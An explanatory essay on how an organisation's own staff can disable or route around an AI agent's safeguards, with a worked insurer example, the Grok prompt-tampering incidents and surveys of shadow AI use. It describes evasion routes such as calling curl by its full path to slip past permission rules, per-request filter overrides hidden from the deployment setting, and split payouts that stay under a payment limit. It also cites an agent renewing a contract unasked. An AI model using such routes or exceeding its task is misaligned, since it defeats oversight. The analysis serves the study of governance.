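# AI oversight that holds up against the deploying organisation's own staff

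## How AI agents are deployed and who can change their safeguards

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running commands, sending payments or changing records. Companies use agents to write software, process invoices and settle insurance claims. They also set up safeguards, which are checks that limit, review, stop or record what an agent does. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the agent in its own business, usually controls the settings of these safeguards. Its developers, managers and other staff can therefore switch a check off to save time or money, and people outside the organisation may never find out. Oversight that holds up against the deployer's own staff would either prevent this or expose it.

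### From the provider to the employee

An AI agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. The agent plans a step, carries it out, checks the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until it has finished or needs human input. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an employee who hands the receipts from a business trip to an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude. The agent reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the expense. If the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

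Anthropic counts four parts in an AI agent: the model, the tools it can use, the environment it runs in, and a harness, the software that gives the model instructions and limits. These parts can come from different companies. A provider makes the model or the whole agent product, the deployer connects it to its own files and systems, and an employee gives it work. Allianz, the insurance group, announced a partnership of this kind with Anthropic in January 2026.

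The EU's AI Act divides providers, in the ordinary sense of the word, into companies that make general-purpose models and companies that build systems on top of them, and it separates both from deployers. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), model makers generally have more expertise and resources, while companies further down the chain better understand where the agent will work and what it will be used for.

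*Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, describes two ways to deploy an agent. In the first, the deployer runs the agent on infrastructure it controls, manages the passwords and access rights, and uses the provider only for the model's output. In the second, the provider operates the platform and the harness, and the deployer decides who may use the agent, which data it can reach and when a person must approve its actions. Many deployments mix the two. In every case the deployer grants the agent its authority, and OpenAI holds the deployer responsible for the outcome.

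A deployed agent's configuration consists of the choices that determine how it behaves: the model version, instructions, permissions, filters, monitors and logging. Liu (2026), in the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, observes that such choices, including which actions need approval and how long to keep session records, are both operational and governance decisions. In practice, an engineer may make them by editing a file during routine work.

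### The layers where a safeguard can sit

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides agent security into models, system guardrails, harnesses and tools. Dividing it further into eight layers makes it easier to see who can change each one.

The innermost layer is the model's own training, which providers use to make it refuse certain requests whatever the customer's instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a small group of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger group of defaults that they can. Only the provider can change a hard rule, but a deployer can choose a different model, and people using the deployer's chat service have no sure way to tell that it has done so.

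The next safeguard is the provider's filters, separate programs that scan a model's inputs and outputs. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform through which businesses run AI models, grades text for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and by default blocks anything of medium severity or above. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can relax that threshold to block only high-severity content, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn these filters off entirely. A separate filter for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) is on by default, but any customer can turn it off without approval.

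Microsoft therefore has a say in the largest change but not in the smaller ones, and colleagues may have even less say. In the newer version of the platform, only people with an account owner's role or higher can configure these guardrails. But a developer's program can specify a different custom filter for a single request, overriding the deployment's own. Anyone who later checked the deployment's setting would still see the stricter filter. These filters also do little to catch many business errors, such as a wrongly paid claim, because they screen for content such as hate speech.

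The third layer is the deployer's written instructions, such as a rule that the agent must flag any expense above $100. Anyone who can edit the text can change the rule, and others will notice only if the company keeps the text somewhere that records revisions. Instructions also influence what the model attempts without blocking any action, and OpenAI calls them "a weak defense" on their own.

Permission rules can block an agent's actions whatever the model produces, because ordinary software enforces them. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, is a well-documented example. Each rule allows an action, forbids it or makes the agent ask the developer first. The program checks the forbidding rules first, then the asking rules, then the allowing ones, and applies the first match. According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer who is asked for permission can often choose "Yes, and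 don't ask again", which for a command saves a standing permission in a file on the developer's machine. The whole team shares project settings, while local settings apply to one person. Permission rules from the different levels are combined, so a private permission cannot cancel a shared prohibition. It does stop questions that the program would otherwise ask, and teammates do not see the change. The developer can also start the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts, unless an administrator has disabled that mode.

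A sandbox is a confined space on a computer that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. Permission rules in Claude Code match the text of a command, so a rule against the download program *curl* does not block the same program when the agent calls it by its full location on the disk. A sandbox makes up for this gap by cutting off the connection itself. OpenAI warns that a harness does not supply this isolation on its own, so the protection depends on whoever runs the machine, which may be the provider, the deployer's administrators or a developer with a laptop. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* explains that if an administrator centrally sends out a Claude Code setting that weakens the sandbox's isolation, each developer in an interactive session sees a dialog describing the setting and must accept it before work continues.

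Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an automated monitor, a classifier model that reviews each action before it runs, looking for mass deletion, data theft or malicious code. It blocks actions it rates as risky, and after repeated blocks the program asks the user. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier lets some risky actions through, blocks some harmless ones, and may add a little cost and delay. Developers turn the mode on for themselves, and administrators can disable it for everyone. Disabling it does not necessarily loosen oversight, because the agent asks a person by default. Some developers use neither auto mode nor the default and skip the checks entirely, according to the post.

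Human approval covers the cases that no fixed rule anticipates. OpenAI imagines an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing would commit the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A person would probably catch this if they read the request. Anthropic reports that when a task needs dozens of approvals, users sometimes stop paying attention to them. Approval then no longer works as a check, but a record of configuration changes would not show this because the deployer's setting is still the same.

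The last layer is logging, which doesn't block any actions, but without it the failures of the other layers are hard to reconstruct. OpenAI's minimum log includes who started the task, which agent ran it, what policy applied, what the agent did and to what destination, who approved it, and what changed as a result. A log of the agent's actions does not necessarily show who changed the agent's settings. For organisation-wide changes to Claude Code, Anthropic keeps a second record that names the account and device and refers to the old and new values. The customer can obtain this record, so its own auditors could find such a change if they looked, but an outsider would need the company's help.

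Several of these layers exist only if the deployer builds them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the toolkits that developers use to build agents. OpenAI's kit includes checks on inputs and outputs and a trace of each run, but leaves the deployer to add enforcement at the level of individual actions. CrewAI, a kit for teams of agents, includes roles but leaves the deployer to build the mechanism that enforces them. A company's agent can therefore lack a safeguard because nobody built it, without anyone having switched it off.

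### An insurer's claims agent

An insurer might use an agent to settle small claims on home contents policies. The agent reads the claim and the uploaded receipts, checks the policy, decides what is due and pays it. Four safeguards apply to the agent.

| Safeguard | What it does | Who can change it | Who else would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment limit | Holds any payout above 500 dollars until a claims handler approves it | The administrator of the payment system | Claims handlers, when fewer cases reach them |
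| List of permitted tools | Lets the agent read policies, write to customers and pay claims, and nothing else | The developer | Colleagues, if the list sits in a shared file |
| Monitor | Reviews each planned action and can halt the agent | The developer or the administrator | Perhaps nobody, if the agent runs normally |
| Log | Records every action, its result and any approval | The administrator of the server that holds it | Anyone who later looks for a missing entry |

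Real insurers already work in similar ways. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. Seven agents divide the work, including one that checks the cover, one that confirms the weather and one that looks for fraud. The last writes a summary for an employee, who decides on the payment. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," a company executive said. By contrast, Allianz's German pet insurance business processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025, according to the company's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. An insurer can evidently choose to have a person decide each payment for one product and drop that requirement for another.

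Suppose a storm cuts the power to a city and thousands of claims reach the imagined insurer overnight. The claims handlers face a long queue of payouts above the limit. Raising the limit to 5,000 dollars would clear most of the queue, but the handlers would lose the chance to catch mistakes for which customers may still blame them. The developer has spent a week on complaints that the monitor halts legitimate claims. Disabling the monitor would end the complaints but leave nothing to catch a bug in the agent. The administrator has the rights to make both changes, but would gain mainly an end to other people's requests, and any record of the change would carry the administrator's name.

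The director of claims is responsible for costs and waiting times. Removing the checks improves both immediately, while a fraud loss or a fine may come years later or never. The provider may earn more when the agent handles more claims, but a public failure would hurt its reputation. If the agent runs on the insurer's own machines, the provider may not know that the checks have been removed.

Policyholders can also gain from faster handling, and an honest claimant may welcome one fewer check. Allianz reports that automation cut the time to handle small food claims in Australia from about seven days to less than one. However, the four safeguards do not all protect the same people. The payment limit protects the insurer by holding back large payouts, but it does not help a customer whose valid claim the agent wrongly refuses. Allianz Australia deals with that risk separately, by sending possible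 rejections to experienced handlers. A wrongly refused customer depends on the monitor, which might stop the error, and on the log, which might later prove it. The insurer saves money on a wrongful refusal, at least until someone complains, so it has less reason to maintain these two safeguards. The regulator gains nothing from their removal and loses the evidence it would need to investigate.

### Safeguards that depend on the deployer's wishes

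Security guidance for agents concentrates on mistakes by the agent and manipulation by outsiders. OpenAI's guide also lists tampering with controls and audit records among the failures to test for, and it warns that burdensome controls push users towards less governed tools. But its remedies are instructions to the deployer's security team, and it assumes the team is willing and able to carry them out.

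Designs for agent oversight often assume that the deploying organisation can be trusted. *HGC* (2026), a scheme for companies that switch between agent providers, makes the host company the authority over policy, access and the official record. The agent must send every request that touches a protected system to the host and cannot bypass this check. This constrains the agent and limits the provider's power over the host, but the host can still rewrite the policy.

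Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, makes a serious case for giving the deployer that position. He argues that a provider cannot know a customer's contracts, local regulations or internal chain of approval, and that a provider with the final say on each action would hold "authority without consequence". He concludes that final authority over an action should rest with the organisation that authorises it and answers for the result. Wang is promoting his own control system, but his point about local knowledge does not depend on it, and he leaves providers a strong role in deciding which models are safe to release.

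His argument is weaker where the consequences fall on someone else. The insurer loses money when it pays out too much, but much of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the policyholder, and the director who wanted a shorter queue may have changed jobs before anyone discovers the error. Most of the safeguards described above work only as long as the deployer wants them on. If the director decides that the monitor is too expensive, an administrator can remove it with the permissions the system already grants, without stealing a password or exploiting a flaw.

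## What counts as disabling a safeguard

Circumvention means making a safeguard ineffective without the consent of whoever is entitled to change it. A person can do this by switching the safeguard off or by defeating its purpose without changing any settings. For example, an employee of the imagined insurer could split a 900-dollar payout into two payments of 450 dollars, each below the 500-dollar limit, so that no claims handler would see the payout.

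Having access to a setting does not by itself entitle someone to change it. The payment system's software lets its administrator change the limit, but company policy, a contract or the law may give that decision to the head of finance. If the insurer has never settled who decides on the limit, its staff may honestly disagree about whether a particular change was circumvention.

More than one party can have authority over the same safeguard. For instance, customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off its content filters. A customer who gets that approval by lying about the intended use has circumvented the filters. The definition doesn't depend on motive or harm. An employee who circumvents a safeguard may mean well, and often no harm will result.

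### Cases near the boundary

Suppose a manager at the insurer raises the payment limit to 5,000 dollars during the storm, without review. If company policy lets the manager set the limit alone, this is legitimate reconfiguration, even if unwise. If policy requires a second person to review the change, it is circumvention, even if the reviewer would have agreed. The review exists to catch the manager's mistakes, which the manager is poorly placed to recognise. An auditor who looked only at the new limit could not tell which had happened.

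Gradual loosening is harder to classify. If the insurer raised the limit by 20% every quarter, with proper approval each time, it would reach about 2,150 dollars after two years. This would not be circumvention, but nobody would have approved the fourfold increase as a whole. Comparing each new limit with the original, as well as with the previous quarter's, would expose the problem. Gradual loosening becomes circumvention if someone deliberately keeps each step small enough to avoid a review that a larger change would trigger.

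Software developers often turn off an agent's approval prompts inside an isolated container, a sealed-off environment with its own copy of the files. If the container holds no passwords and has no connection to the company's systems, the agent can do little harm beyond damaging the copy. An employer may reasonably allow this, because the isolation provides the protection that the prompts otherwise would. If the employer requires prompts everywhere, turning them off is circumvention, though probably harmless. Where an employer does allow it, the permission stops applying if a developer connects the container to the live customer database, because that removes the isolation that justified it.

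If a clerk approves every payout request, the log shows a named person authorising each one, whether or not the clerk read it. A perfect approval rate proves little, because the requests may all have been sound. But if 1,200 requests arrive in an eight-hour shift, the clerk has 24 seconds for each and will probably stop reading them, as people who supervise coding agents often do. The safeguard has then failed through inattention, and much of the responsibility lies with whoever set the staffing level. If the clerk wrote a small program to press the approve button, that would be circumvention, because it would remove the human judgement the employer wanted while making it look as if a person was still deciding. Deliberately approving everything unread is also circumvention, but is much harder to prove.

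Using an unapproved tool bypasses a safeguard without disabling it. A claims handler who pastes a customer's file into a personal chatbot account has not touched the insurer's monitor, which still reviews everything the approved agent does. The handler may have broken a company rule, and the customer's data may be at greater risk. However, making the monitor harder to switch off would not help, because the handler never switched it off. The insurer would have to detect the other tool, block it, or offer one the handler would rather use.

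### Who is defeating whose control

An employer can defend a control against an employee who tries to defeat it by removing the employee's access to the setting, requiring a colleague to approve changes, and storing the log on a server the employee cannot reach. These defences assume that somebody with power over the employee wants the control to work.

Internal controls are much weaker when the organisation itself defeats a safeguard that the provider, the regulator or the public wants. The people who hold the passwords and keep the logs then either gave the order or report to those who did. A rule that two employees must approve each change achieves little if both answer to the same director. Outsiders need either records that the organisation cannot edit or the right to inspect its systems themselves.

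The same action can belong to either case. Suppose the insurer's director of claims orders an administrator to switch the monitor off before a deadline. If the board has reserved that decision for its risk committee, the director is defeating the organisation's own control, and the committee could have prevented this by keeping the access rights to itself. If the board knows and approves, the organisation has made the decision. But if a contract with the provider or a condition set by the regulator requires the monitor, nobody inside the insurer can waive it, and the order circumvents a control imposed from outside.

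If there is no such contract or condition, the order is legitimate reconfiguration, even though policyholders bear much of the risk. Uber itself likewise decided to disable a factory-fitted emergency braking system on its self-driving test cars, so nobody had to bypass the company to do it. Defining circumvention by entitlement is uncomfortable, because the people who most want a safeguard may have no right to insist on it. But if anyone's wish for a safeguard were enough, almost every change to an agent would count as circumvention, which would be worse. Policyholders are better served by a law or an enforceable promise that gives them, or someone acting for them, a say.

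### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Two incidents in 2025 show how hard it can be for outsiders to establish who defeated whose control. Both involved Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI makes and runs on his social network, X. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, and *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports that Musk has announced another name for it, SpaceXSI. In both incidents, somebody had altered Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Grok was answering questions, not acting as an agent, but agents depend on such instructions too.

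In February 2025, within days of Grok 3's release, a user asked it who spread the most disinformation on X and demanded to see its instructions. According to Futurism's *Get Grokked*, the reply included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed that the order was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his explanation that an employee had added it because they thought it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

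"If you ask me, the system is working as it should," Babuschkin said of xAI letting users see the prompt. Users did find the line quickly, but one employee had been able to change what a public chatbot would say about the company's owner. The discovery also depended on Grok reciting its instructions when asked. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), those instructions included a line against displaying them, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep the text from slipping into answers by accident.

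By Babuschkin's account, an employee made the change against xAI's wishes. This is a doubtful example of circumvention, because Babuschkin did not describe any check that the employee evaded. If xAI required a review, the employee skipped it; otherwise, the change was unauthorised but bypassed no safeguard.

The May incident was easier to notice. At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to people on X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how, for several hours that day, the account gave many people irrelevant remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence behind it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists some of their questions, which were about the names of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's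 salary and a wrestling match. Users posted the replies, and the broadcaster CNBC got similar ones when it tried.

xAI published an explanation the next day, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. It stated that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had got round the company's code review, the procedure for checking changes before they take effect. The company promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and record revisions to it, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed. xAI had also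 reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

xAI left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the incident. It did not name the person responsible, explain how the change had got past review, or release the instruction itself. The wording in circulation came from Grok's own replies, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* recounts, and chatbots can invent such text. When Grok later cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, xAI blamed the same unauthorised change. Without the wording, nobody outside the company could check whether that was plausible.

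If xAI's account is accurate, the May change is a clear case of staff acting against the organisation, because somebody circumvented a review that the company wanted to work. Newsday (2025) reported that an employee had made the change, although xAI's statement only implied this by promising tighter checks on employees. The description of the change as "unauthorized" also comes from xAI. Musk had previously repeated similar claims about South Africa, and the unauthorised line in February had also suited the company's owner. If a senior person had ordered the May change, the organisation would have been acting against the public, and tighter checks on employees would not have addressed the problem. There is no public evidence of such an order, but xAI controls the records that could rule it out, so outsiders have to rely on its account.

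Users reported the problem in both months, and in May they could do so quickly because the replies were absurd. An instruction that slightly altered answers about South Africa, without affecting unrelated topics such as baseball, might have stayed in place much longer. Round-the-clock monitoring would probably also have trouble detecting such an instruction, since each answer would look reasonable by itself.

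### What published prompts can and cannot show

xAI kept its promise to publish. xAI maintains a public collection of prompts for the Grok assistant and for the account on X. In a comparison of eight companies, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only xAI and Anthropic published the prompts of their leading chatbots. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers did not.

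Published prompts let outsiders see changes that a company has approved. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and the line appeared in its public instructions (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Later that month, the company found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, would search for what Musk or xAI had said, so it added a line requiring answers to come from independent analysis. The programmer Simon Willison (2026, *13 posts tagged "xai"*) could quote the addition word for word and link to the revision that introduced it. Because nobody had circumvented anything, checks on employees would not have helped someone who objected to these edits, but publication let them see the exact wording.

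The published prompts did not include every instruction Grok was running on, however. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to other code had brought obsolete instructions back into use for 16 hours. One of them was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* points out that this text was missing from the history of the published prompts, so anyone relying on them would have been reading the wrong instructions.

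xAI described this as an accident, but someone who wanted to hide an instruction could exploit the same gap between the published prompt and the one in use. Willison observed that xAI was updating the collection by hand and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically. That would prevent many honest mistakes, but xAI would still control the publishing program. The files are also largely templates that software fills in before the model receives the text, so even an accurate copy may differ from the final prompt.

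Asking the chatbot for its prompt worked in February, but it is not a dependable alternative. In July a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison at first treated this as a deliberate restriction, then added that it might be a display fault. Another user extracted a prompt, but Willison concluded that it was impossible to be sure whether it was Grok 4 Heavy's own or the ordinary Grok 4's, which Grok 4 Heavy might have found through a search.

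Even a complete and current prompt is only part of a configuration. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a new prompt alone could explain Grok's antisemitism, because a similar edit would not push other companies' models so far. If Bicking is right, the more important weakness lay in the model's training or in other safeguards, which the published prompts do not cover. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its own website and mobile apps, not to the service other businesses use to build on its models, so a policyholder could read them all and learn nothing about an insurer's instructions to its claims agent.

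Whether users can check an AI's instructions also depends on who runs the software. In July 2026 xAI released the code of Grok Build, its agent for programmers, after users complained that it had been uploading their files to the company. Willison found the agent's main prompt in the code, but xAI had published everything as a single revision, so readers could not see how the prompt had changed. Programmers who build the agent from that code can at least know which instructions their own copy contains. People who put questions to Grok on X cannot, because that software runs on xAI's servers.

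## Why employees work around security rules: evidence from shadow IT

Shadow IT is the hardware, software and online services that employees use for work without their organisation's approval, and often without its knowledge. Shadow AI is AI tools used in the same way, such as the personal chatbot account into which the insurer's claims handler pasted a customer's file. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts that Samsung banned generative AI for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Researchers studied why employees work around security rules long before companies had AI agents, and their findings bear on whether staff will switch off an agent's safeguards.

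### Careful staff who break the rules

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) found an explanation for why staff ignore security policies other than the ignorance or disobedience that security managers have often blamed. It drew on interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company, who worked in Britain or the United States in jobs ranging from customer service to network maintenance. The interviewers asked them only to describe their experience of the company's security policies, not to confess to anything.

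All 118 employees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many still broke the rules because the rules got in the way of the work the company judged them on. Security procedures had slowed 47 of them down. Controls had blocked the work of 53, and 43 had responded to a block by using methods outside the policy.

Colleagues taught one employee to receive documents that the company's systems blocked by asking the sender to change the file extension. Thirteen people described staff logging in with a colleague's account. In one case, a new team member waited about four months for access and got it shortly before leaving. Another employee moved files on an unencrypted memory stick and deleted the copy afterwards.

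Employees who want to be secure, but think they cannot follow the official rule, build a substitute that lets them get on with the job. Kirlappos and colleagues call this "shadow security". The substitutes may protect less than the employees believe. For instance, deleting a file from a memory stick does not reliably erase it.

The interviewees volunteered through a notice in the company newsletter, so people with no interest in security may have stayed away. The counts also show how many people mentioned a practice, not how many had done it. Kirlappos (2016) later extended the work to a second large organisation in a doctoral thesis, with 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses in all, and again attributed the workarounds to security measures that reduced staff productivity too much. He also found that trust between colleagues tended to prevail over security rules, which helps explain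 the shared logins.

### The compliance budget

Staff may break even a rule that takes little effort, because they have many others to follow. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two companies and concluded that people weigh the personal drawbacks and benefits of complying, as well as the effect on the organisation. Each password, warning and form uses up some of the effort a person is willing to put into security, and compliance falls once that effort runs out.

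Suppose an employee of the imagined insurer will put up with 30 minutes of security work a day. Logging in and encrypting files take 20 minutes. If the agent's monitor halts four legitimate claims and each takes five minutes to release, the total comes to 40 minutes and the employee will start skipping some of it. The employee may stop encrypting files rather than bypass the monitor, if that is easier to get away with, and whoever runs the monitor would never learn that it had caused the problem.

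Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed an employee who carried two company laptops, an unlocked one for installing software and a locked one for daily work. The researchers warned that this burden quickly uses up the effort people are willing to put into following security rules, after which they may travel with only the unlocked laptop. The extra restriction would then have moved the employee's daily work onto the less restricted machine.

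Seventeen interviews cannot show how large an employee's budget is, and employees probably could not say themselves. They also judge the drawbacks and benefits with limited knowledge. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), a post by University College London researchers on the blog Bentham's Gaze, describes staff who settle for security that seems good enough in the time they have. The idea of a budget is still useful to a company setting up an agent, because it implies that a false alarm does harm beyond the minutes it wastes.

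### Shadow IT in one Dutch company

*Who is the IT Department Anyway?* (van Acken, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) measured shadow IT in the Dutch branch of a large professional services company. The branch has more than 5,000 employees, most of whom work on client projects. The researchers invited 2,000 of them to take a survey, received 450 usable responses and interviewed 32 people.

| Type of shadow IT | Client projects | General work | Personal use |
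|---|---|---|---|
| Applications that staff installed themselves | 64% | 46% | 52% |
| Unapproved cloud services, such as file storage | 28% | 19% | 48% |
| Tools that staff made themselves, such as spreadsheets | 20% | 12% | 10% |

Another 24% used private devices or personal email for work. Not all of this broke the company's rules, which forbade outside tools for business tasks but implicitly allowed them for private ones. The ban was also weaker in practice, because staff could install unlisted software once they had typed a reason. One employee said the reason was always a client project.

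Every type of shadow IT appeared in every department and at every rank. Management used more unapproved conferencing tools than other departments and support staff used fewer, while senior managers used more than juniors. This is roughly what one would expect given how many outside meetings each group attends. Van Acken and colleagues found no significant differences between groups in the use of home-made tools or private devices. However, only about eight respondents came from the IT department and 26 from management, so the survey could easily have missed real differences. The researchers also ran a separate test for each tool, setting and group, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance.

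The interviews tell us more about why staff used unapproved tools than the comparisons do. Ten people said the approved tools lacked a function they needed, eight cited habit, and four said a client required the one they used. Seventeen did not know the relevant policy. The company had a procedure for getting a tool approved, but staff rarely used it. One said, "I don't even know who IT is," and added that asking risked a refusal.

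Most of these people knew the dangers, and 23 of the 32 mentioned data leaks. Van Acken and colleagues sorted their attitudes into four cautious mindsets and six that favoured taking risks. The most common cautious mindset, which 17 people expressed, was a wish to avoid bad consequences. Among the risk-taking mindsets, 11 people assumed that everybody has enough common sense to manage without discussing the subject. Six believed the company's systems would catch anything dangerous, five trusted a tool because their team had used it for years without trouble, and five would bend a rule to meet a deadline. Overall, 23 people expressed cautious attitudes and 22 expressed risk-taking ones, so at least 13 of the 32 expressed both.

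The six who relied on the company's systems point to a risk in putting several safeguards around an agent. A developer who believes that the payment limit will stop any serious error may see little harm in switching off the monitor. But the study provides no direct evidence about such developers. The researchers could not recruit anyone from the IT department for an interview, so they missed many of the people who would have the rights to change a safeguard.

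### How many people use unapproved AI

Estimates of shadow AI in six surveys range from about 27%, in 1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025), to 66%, in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026), a post for PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations. Three other surveys are by the computer maker Lenovo (covered in HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*), the security company BlackFog (IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026) and the security publisher Cybernews (Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*). Academics led only the sixth, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), for which Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues questioned more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries.

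| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 5,200 desk workers in six countries | Having used AI applications that their employer did not buy or approve | 27% |
| Lenovo, in HCAMag | 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries | Using AI outside the IT department's oversight | 20% to 33% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI at work | Having used AI in ways that broke company policy | 44% |
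| BlackFog, in IT Brief New Zealand | 2,000 employees of larger British and American companies | Using AI tools that their employer had not approved | 49% |
| Cybernews, in Journal of Accountancy | More than 1,000 US employees | Using AI tools without formal approval | 59% |
| PagerDuty, in Janke | 1,250 office professionals at large companies in four countries | Having used AI at work while believing that policy forbade it | 66% |

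The percentages differ partly because they cover different groups. The Melbourne survey's 44% is a share of employees who use AI. Since 27% of employees never use it, the share of all employees would be about 32%. Janke describes PagerDuty's 66% as a share of all office professionals in one place and of those who have used AI in another.

Cybernews's figure of 59% for unapproved AI use cannot describe American workers in general, because fewer than half of them used any AI at work when Cybernews ran its survey in August 2025. A Gallup poll of more than 23,000 US workers, reported by HR Dive, found that only 45% used AI at work at least a few times a year that quarter. The share reached half in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. The survey must therefore have reached a group unusually keen on AI.

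The surveys also asked different questions, but this does not explain which figures are highest. Knowingly breaking a rule ought to be rarer than using an unapproved tool, yet PagerDuty asked about the first and got the highest figure. In 1Password's 2024 survey, only 22% of employees admitted to knowingly violating company rules on generative AI. Growth in AI use may explain some of the gap between the two surveys, as may PagerDuty's decision to survey only companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Results also depend on how often someone must break policy to be counted. The Melbourne survey's 44% includes people who did so "rarely", and without them the share is 31%.

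All the figures are self-reported, and many employees do not know the rules. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of AI users had used it at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of a software organisation, found that 59 of 65 respondents were either unaware of any AI policy or unclear about its details. These employees can break a rule without reporting it, or report breaking one that does not exist. Others may conceal what they do. In the Melbourne survey, 61% of AI users had avoided revealing their use, and the researchers suspect that some people played down their behaviour even though the survey was anonymous.

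Most sponsors sell a remedy, so they have an interest in alarming results. They also choose the sample, the wording and the headline. But 1Password sells access security and published the lowest single figure in the table, so the sponsors' interests do not explain the whole spread. Companies that sell AI also benefit from showing demand for it. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work. Bringing a tool does not necessarily break the rules, and Microsoft sells employers an alternative to those tools.

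As a share of the whole workforce, the figures from 1Password, Lenovo and the Melbourne survey are all roughly a fifth to a third. That range is more plausible for employees in general than two-thirds, although the Melbourne survey counted any breach of AI policy, including misuse of approved tools.

Banning generative AI does not seem to stop many employees from putting company information into public tools. In the Melbourne survey, 67% of AI users whose employer had banned generative AI had put company information or copyrighted material into public tools, against 33% where the employer had no policy. This does not show that bans cause uploads, because some companies, like Samsung, impose a ban after staff have already uploaded something, and only 6% of employees reported a ban. But employees who face a ban may have no approved tool to use instead.

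### Managers who know

Many employees use unapproved AI tools with their manager's knowledge. In the Cybernews survey, 57% of people who used such tools said their direct manager knew and approved. Another 16% said their manager did not care, according to *Shadow AI Is the Silent Data Risk Taking Over Workplaces*. Only 10% of all employees surveyed said their company strictly prohibited unapproved AI, while 16% said their company actively encouraged it.

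These are employees' accounts of what their managers think, and some employees may have taken silence for consent. PagerDuty's respondents describe a harsher workplace. A third of those who used AI for work said they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers or leaders, and 48% of those who had used it outside company policy had faced formal consequences such as a warning. The two surveys sampled different companies, so both could be accurate.

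Managers can have good reasons to tolerate unauthorised AI use. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. A ban on generative AI can make them slower than their colleagues, and three of them used it anyway on a personal laptop. Another, who sometimes supervises colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to such use when people seemed responsible and their work improved.

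Senior people also break the rules. Cybernews found that 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved AI, compared with 73% of managers and 62% of professionals, according to TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work*. A survey by the security company UpGuard found that executives had the highest regular use, but middle managers and junior employees had the highest overall use, TechCentral.ie reports. BlackFog found that 69% of presidents and top executives thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff.

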